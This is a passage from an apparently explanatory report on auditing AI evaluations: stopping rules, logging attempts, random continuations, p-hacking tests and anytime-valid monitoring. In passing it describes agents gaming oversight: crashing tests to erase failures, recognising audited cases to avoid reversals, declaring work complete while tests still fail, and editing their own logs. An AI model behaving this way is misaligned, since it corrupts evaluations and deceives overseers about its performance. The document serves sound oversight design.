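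If part of the rule must stay secret, the overseer can deposit a sealed copy with an independent party or publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the document that no one can turn back into its text. Once the overseer reveals the document, others can confirm that it matches the code. The document should include a long random number. Otherwise, someone could find a simple secret, such as a passing score between 0 and 100, by trying every possibility. The ICH similarly allows trials to put the details of a rule in a confidential appendix that only designated staff outside the trial team can read.

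Committing to a stopping rule can cause problems if an agent shows an unexpected dangerous behaviour that the rule doesn't mention. The overseer should be free to stop and reject the agent. The ICH handles a similar problem by generally recommending non-binding rules for stopping when a treatment looks ineffective. The committee can ignore such a rule without raising the false positive rate, because the thresholds for success don't rely on it. An AI overseer can likewise stay free to reject a system early or continue after a poor run, as long as the threshold for acceptance is fixed. In the betting game described earlier, the $20 threshold remains valid in either case.

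The default at the cap should also be fixed in advance. In the earlier example with 20 honest items of evidence, changing the default from "reject" to "accept" raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 1% to 71%. An overseer who chose the default after reaching the cap could decide most cases by preference. For a new system, the safer default is usually to withhold approval. For a system already on sale, keeping it on sale by default would reward a developer who stalls, so the overseer could let permission expire at the cap unless the evidence supports renewal. Expiry could also remove a good system because the evaluators were slow. Allowing one extension, with a length set in advance and only when the overseer caused the delay, would limit that risk.

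To make the commitment checkable, the overseer should number every attempt before it starts and log how it ended. If the numbers run from 1 to 10 and only three results appear, outsiders know that seven are missing. The log should include the overseer's own abandoned runs and any that crashed. If crashed runs don't count, an agent that can crash its test environment can erase an attempt that is going badly. The overseer can prevent this by counting a crash as a failure unless an independent check finds that the agent didn't cause it.

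The log should also include the results that arrive after the decision to stop. Trials often collect more data while staff are still checking the interim results, and the ICH wants sponsors to report the analysis both with and without these data. The same problem arises when an AI evaluation runs many tasks in parallel. If 40 runs are still in progress when the score reaches the threshold, the evaluator should let them finish and report the score with and without them, because their results had no part in the decision to stop.

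## Auditing past endings for manipulation

Results that arrive after a decision to stop can show whether it was premature. An overseer can collect them deliberately by letting some cases continue after that decision, which is the most direct way to measure how often stopping early changes the verdict. Looking for patterns in past endings takes less work because the records already exist, but the patterns are harder to interpret.

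### Continuing a random sample to full length

An overseer with many cases can run a random sample to full length, as Pilditch did with every evaluation in the test of optstop:

1. When the rule calls for a stop, record the verdict.
2. Draw at random, with a probability fixed in advance, such as 10%, whether the case continues to the cap.
3. Continue with the same judge and participants, without telling them that the rule has already called for a stop.
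4. Count the cases in which the verdict at full length differs from the recorded one.

If no verdict changes in 300 continued cases, the 95% upper limit on the reversal rate is about 1%, because a true rate of 1% would produce no reversals only 5% of the time. If 15 verdicts change, the estimate is 5%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 8%.

If a well-calibrated judge stops at 95% confidence and the remaining rounds always reveal the truth, 5% of its verdicts should change, so a 5% reversal rate doesn't necessarily indicate manipulation. The chance of seeing no reversals in 300 such cases would be less than one in a million. Seeing none would suggest that the extra rounds added little evidence or that the judge tended to keep its verdict despite new evidence.

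Comparing reversals by who benefited from the ending is more informative. Suppose half of the 300 cases ended just after the winning side had spoken, and that half includes 12 of the 15 reversals. If the two halves had the same underlying reversal rate, a split this uneven would occur about 3% of the time. This would be a good reason to give the losing side a right of reply.

The overseer should decide beforehand how a reversal will affect the case itself. An acceptance that doesn't hold after the extra rounds should lapse. A rejection that turns into an acceptance should go to a separate review, because accepting it automatically would give bad cases a second chance.

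A participant that recognises audited cases can defeat this method. It might end ordinary debates with a misleading claim but save a strong argument for any debate that continues unexpectedly. Suppose 10% of its early wins would be reversed at full length, but it recognises 80% of the audits and prevents reversals in those. The audit would find about 6 reversals in 300 cases, giving an estimate of 2% and an interval of roughly 1% to 4%. Auditing more cases would narrow the interval but would not bring the estimate closer to 10%.

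A debater that can see the judge's confidence will know that a debate has continued past the threshold, so this audit depends on hiding the running score. The overseer can also request one or two extra turns after the verdict in every case, so that an extra turn alone doesn't reveal an audit. If the overseer randomly selects the audited cases before they start, it can compare participants' behaviour before the stopping point in audited and ordinary cases. A systematic difference would suggest that participants could tell them apart.

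### Patterns in how cases end

Three patterns deserve attention, but each can arise without manipulation:

| Pattern | Possible manipulation | Innocent causes | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final scores just above the threshold | A participant retries or continues until it passes | The stopping rule itself, or rounded scores | Simulated honest cases under the same rule |
| Endings that follow one participant's turns | It times its claims so that nobody can reply | It always speaks just before the judge's check, or it is right more often | Endings per opportunity, with a random speaking order |
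| Shorter cases when one side wins | That side rushes the ending | Easier cases, or a rule that needs less evidence for one verdict | Cases of similar difficulty |

Any rule that stops at a threshold produces some bunching. In the earlier betting game, the money must be below $20 before the last pass, which multiplies it by 1.4, so every accepted agent finishes with between $20 and $28. The rule can also make acceptances and rejections differ in length. In the earlier SPRT example, the quickest acceptance takes nine tasks and the quickest rejection takes six.

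These patterns are easier to interpret when records also show the moments when a process could have ended but didn't. *p-Hacking and False Discovery in A/B Testing* (Berman, Pekelis and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the A/B testing study described above, had 76,215 daily observations, which made it possible to compare how often experimenters stopped on days when significance was just above or just below a critical level. Final results alone can't support this comparison. Experiments on either side of the level should otherwise be similar, so a jump in stopping suggests that the level itself influenced the decision.

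In an oversight process, a jump in the number of endings at the official threshold only shows that people are following the rule. A jump at some other level, or only when the result favours one party, is more suspicious. Few of the A/B tests ended on Fridays or at weekends, which is also innocent and presumably due to working hours.

Such estimates can depend on the analysis. The earlier version estimated that 57% of experimenters stopped because they had reached 90% confidence, while the later one by Berman and colleagues estimated 73%. The later figure covers only positive effects, which may explain part of the difference.

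### Tests from research on p-hacking

Researchers who suspect p-hacking often have only published results, so they examine the p-curve, the distribution of p-values across many studies. If no effects are real, every p-value is equally likely and the curve is flat. Real effects add small p-values, so the curve falls from left to right. *Detecting p-hacking* (Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich, 2019) proves that for many common tests, a p-curve without p-hacking never rises and has no jumps, whatever the mix of true effects. A hump or jump just below 0.05 is a sign of possible p-hacking.

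They also derived a limit on the curve's height. For a one-sided test of a normally distributed score, the limit at a given p-value is:

exp(z²/2), where z is the score that gives that p-value

At p = 0.05, z is 1.645 and the limit is about 3.9 times the height of a flat curve. Comparing the curve with this limit can reveal manipulation that leaves no hump. If developers run five independent tests of systems exactly at the bar and report only the best p-value, the curve falls smoothly, but its height at 0.05 is 5 × 0.95⁴, or about 4.1, which is above the limit. With three tests, the height at 0.05 would be 2.7, below the limit, but the curve would still exceed the limit at some larger p-values.

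Three features of AI evaluations can produce misleading results:

- Many systems may be worse than the standard. Elliott and colleagues show that a one-sided p-curve can then rise without any p-hacking, although the height limit still holds for p-values up to 0.5.
- Scores often consist of whole numbers of passes. In the earlier 100-task evaluation, 58 passes give a p-value of 6.7% and 59 give 4.4%, with nothing in between, so the curve has gaps and spikes even if everyone is honest.
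- An adaptive stopping rule changes the distribution of final p-values. These tests are therefore better suited to a collection of fixed-length evaluations, such as the scores that developers submit.

Rounding can have a large effect on the results of tests for p-hacking. Elliott and colleagues examined 49,838 tests from economics papers, of which 427 had a test statistic of exactly 2, equivalent to a p-value of 0.046. Four of six detection methods found signs of p-hacking in the rounded data, but none did in the full sample after an adjustment for rounding.

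A p-value distribution with no signs of manipulation is weak evidence of honesty. In simulations for *The Power of Tests for Detecting p-Hacking* (Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich, 2022), tests more easily detected researchers who tried again only after missing a threshold than researchers who always reported their best result. A popular test, which compares the number of p-values in two narrow ranges just below 0.05, often missed both practices. The tests also can't generally distinguish p-hacking from journals' preference for significant results. In an AI audit, they similarly couldn't distinguish a developer who stopped at a lucky moment from one who withheld bad scores.

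Some kinds of selection cannot be detected from the results. *When is p-hacking detectable?* (Faridani, 2025) considers researchers who each run two tests of the same effect and report the higher score. If the true effects follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation equal to the standard error of each test, the reported scores have exactly the same distribution as honest reports of larger effects. But trying again only after missing a threshold always leaves a jump in the distribution of scores at that threshold, though it may take a lot of data to find.

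Faridani also shows that understating the standard error can be undetectable. If researchers report half the true standard error, a two-sided 5% test rejects a true null hypothesis about 33% of the time, but the results look like honest findings of varied effects. Evaluators can understate the standard error by accident if they treat related tasks as independent. When true effects vary, no valid test can reliably detect rare manipulation, where the share of manipulators among n results is on the order of 1/√n (around 1% for 10,000 results).

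Auditors can also manipulate their own analysis. *A meta-analytic investigation of p-hacking in e-commerce experimentation* (2020), an earlier version of the study by Miller and Hosanagar, found an apparent excess of p-values below 0.05 when the histogram bars were 0.04 wide, but not when they were 0.02 wide. It lists six choices an analyst must make in one common test for a jump, including the range of data and the shape of the fitted curve. An auditor should fix these choices before seeing the results. The paper also first estimates how many p-values would fall on each side of 0.05 without manipulation, because even then slightly more would fall just below it than just above it.

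### Monitoring behaviour as it happens

Continuous monitoring can find a change in behaviour before many endings have accumulated. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) adapts the betting method described earlier to this problem. Its first benchmark is an equilibrium, where no player can gain on average by changing only its own behaviour.

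The monitor starts a separate game with $1 for every combination of a player and an alternative action. After each round, it subtracts the payoff that the alternative would have earned from the player's actual payoff, with payoffs scaled between 0 and 1. It then multiplies the money by:

1 − bet size × difference in payoff

If the alternative would have earned 0.6 more and the bet size is 0.05, the money rises by 3%. In equilibrium, no alternative is better on average, so the money does not grow on average. With two players and two actions each, there are four games. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 20%, the monitor raises an alarm when the money in any one game reaches 4/0.2, or $20.

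Gauthier and colleagues simulated 300 runs of such a game at equilibrium, and their monitor raised three false alarms, a rate of 1%. They also simulated a rock-paper-scissors game with 20 players, five of whom chose rock 60% of the time. The monitor took an average of 2,025 rounds to raise an alarm. A version that limits the expected share of alarms that are false, instead of the chance of any false alarm, took an average of 1,248. Using the first 50 rounds to select the ten most suspicious combinations reduced these averages to 1,438 and 802.

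The alarms in this experiment mostly pointed to the other 15 players, who were still choosing evenly. Paper had become a better choice for them because the rest played so much rock. An alarm of this kind therefore shows that the equilibrium has broken down, but not who caused it. It can also miss manipulation entirely, because if every debater's best strategy is to exploit the stopping rule and they all do so, that behaviour is itself an equilibrium.

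For oversight, it is usually better to test whether a participant follows a specified policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. After each observed action, Gauthier and colleagues multiply the money by a likelihood ratio, which is the action's probability under a suspected policy divided by its probability under the specified one. They tested this in a simulated football game where an attacker sometimes played too timidly. The time to detection was roughly proportional to the inverse square of the deviation, so a deviation half as large took about four times as long to find. The same relationship held in a second game, where the monitor was not given the true size of the deviation and spread its bets over five possible sizes.

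The equilibrium test requires the payoffs that participants would have received from actions they didn't take, and working these out may require a model of the process. The policy test requires the probabilities that define acceptable behaviour and at least one plausible deviation.

Suppose agents with no incentive to stop early declare their work complete on 5% of the turns when a required test is still failing. An overseer suspects that a new agent does so on 15% of such turns. Each declaration multiplies the money by 0.15/0.05, or 3, and each turn without one multiplies it by 0.85/0.95, or about 0.89. If the suspicion is right, the money will reach $20 after about 50 such turns on average. But if agents with no incentive to stop early actually declare completion on 10% of such turns for this type of task, the money will also tend to grow when the new agent is one of them, and will eventually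 cause a false alarm. The overseer therefore has to estimate the benchmark rate from comparable tasks.

### When the audit itself should stop

Gauthier and colleagues point out that an auditor who applies an ordinary test to the accumulated results every month and raises an alarm at the first significant one is doing something close to p-hacking. The random continuations therefore need an anytime-valid rule too. Suppose the overseer tolerates a reversal rate of 5% and wants to detect a rate of 10%. Starting from $1, each reversal doubles the money and each unchanged verdict multiplies it by 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95. The auditor can check after every case and raise an alarm at $20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one. If the true rate is 10%, this takes about 160 continued cases on average. An auditor who watches four participants separately should wait for $80 in any one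 game to keep the overall chance of a false alarm to at most 5%.

An auditor also needs to keep to the same question throughout the audit. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) describes analysts of A/B tests who can choose a measure or a group of users after seeing the results, or switch between statistical methods. An auditor could similarly search through participants, topics and types of ending until one looked suspicious. This search can suggest what to investigate, but the auditor should test the suspicion on new cases.

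### The record an audit needs

The previous section recommended numbering every attempt before it starts. An audit of endings needs more detail, including the checks after which the process continued:

| Record | Details | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Every look | Time, last participant to act, whether the rule allowed a stop, and the decision | Whether some moments lead to more endings than others |
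| Every score | Unrounded value, judge's version and who could see it | Whether scores bunch for reasons other than rounding |
| Every attempt | Version tested, result, and any crash or withdrawal | Whether the reported results are a selection |
| Every rule change | Old and new rule, date, author and the results the author had seen | Whether someone changed the rule to suit a result |
| Every reason for ending | The condition that triggered it and who could trigger it | Whether one type of ending favours one party |
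| Every audit draw | Random number, selected case, and early and final verdicts | Whether the auditor left out unwelcome cases |

Software outside the participants' control should write these entries as events happen. An agent that can edit its own log could remove a failed attempt, and a person who explains an ending weeks later may choose the most acceptable reason. The software should record the reason for the ending using a fixed list and store any explanation from a participant separately. For example, if an agent declares its work complete just as its budget runs out, the record should include both facts.
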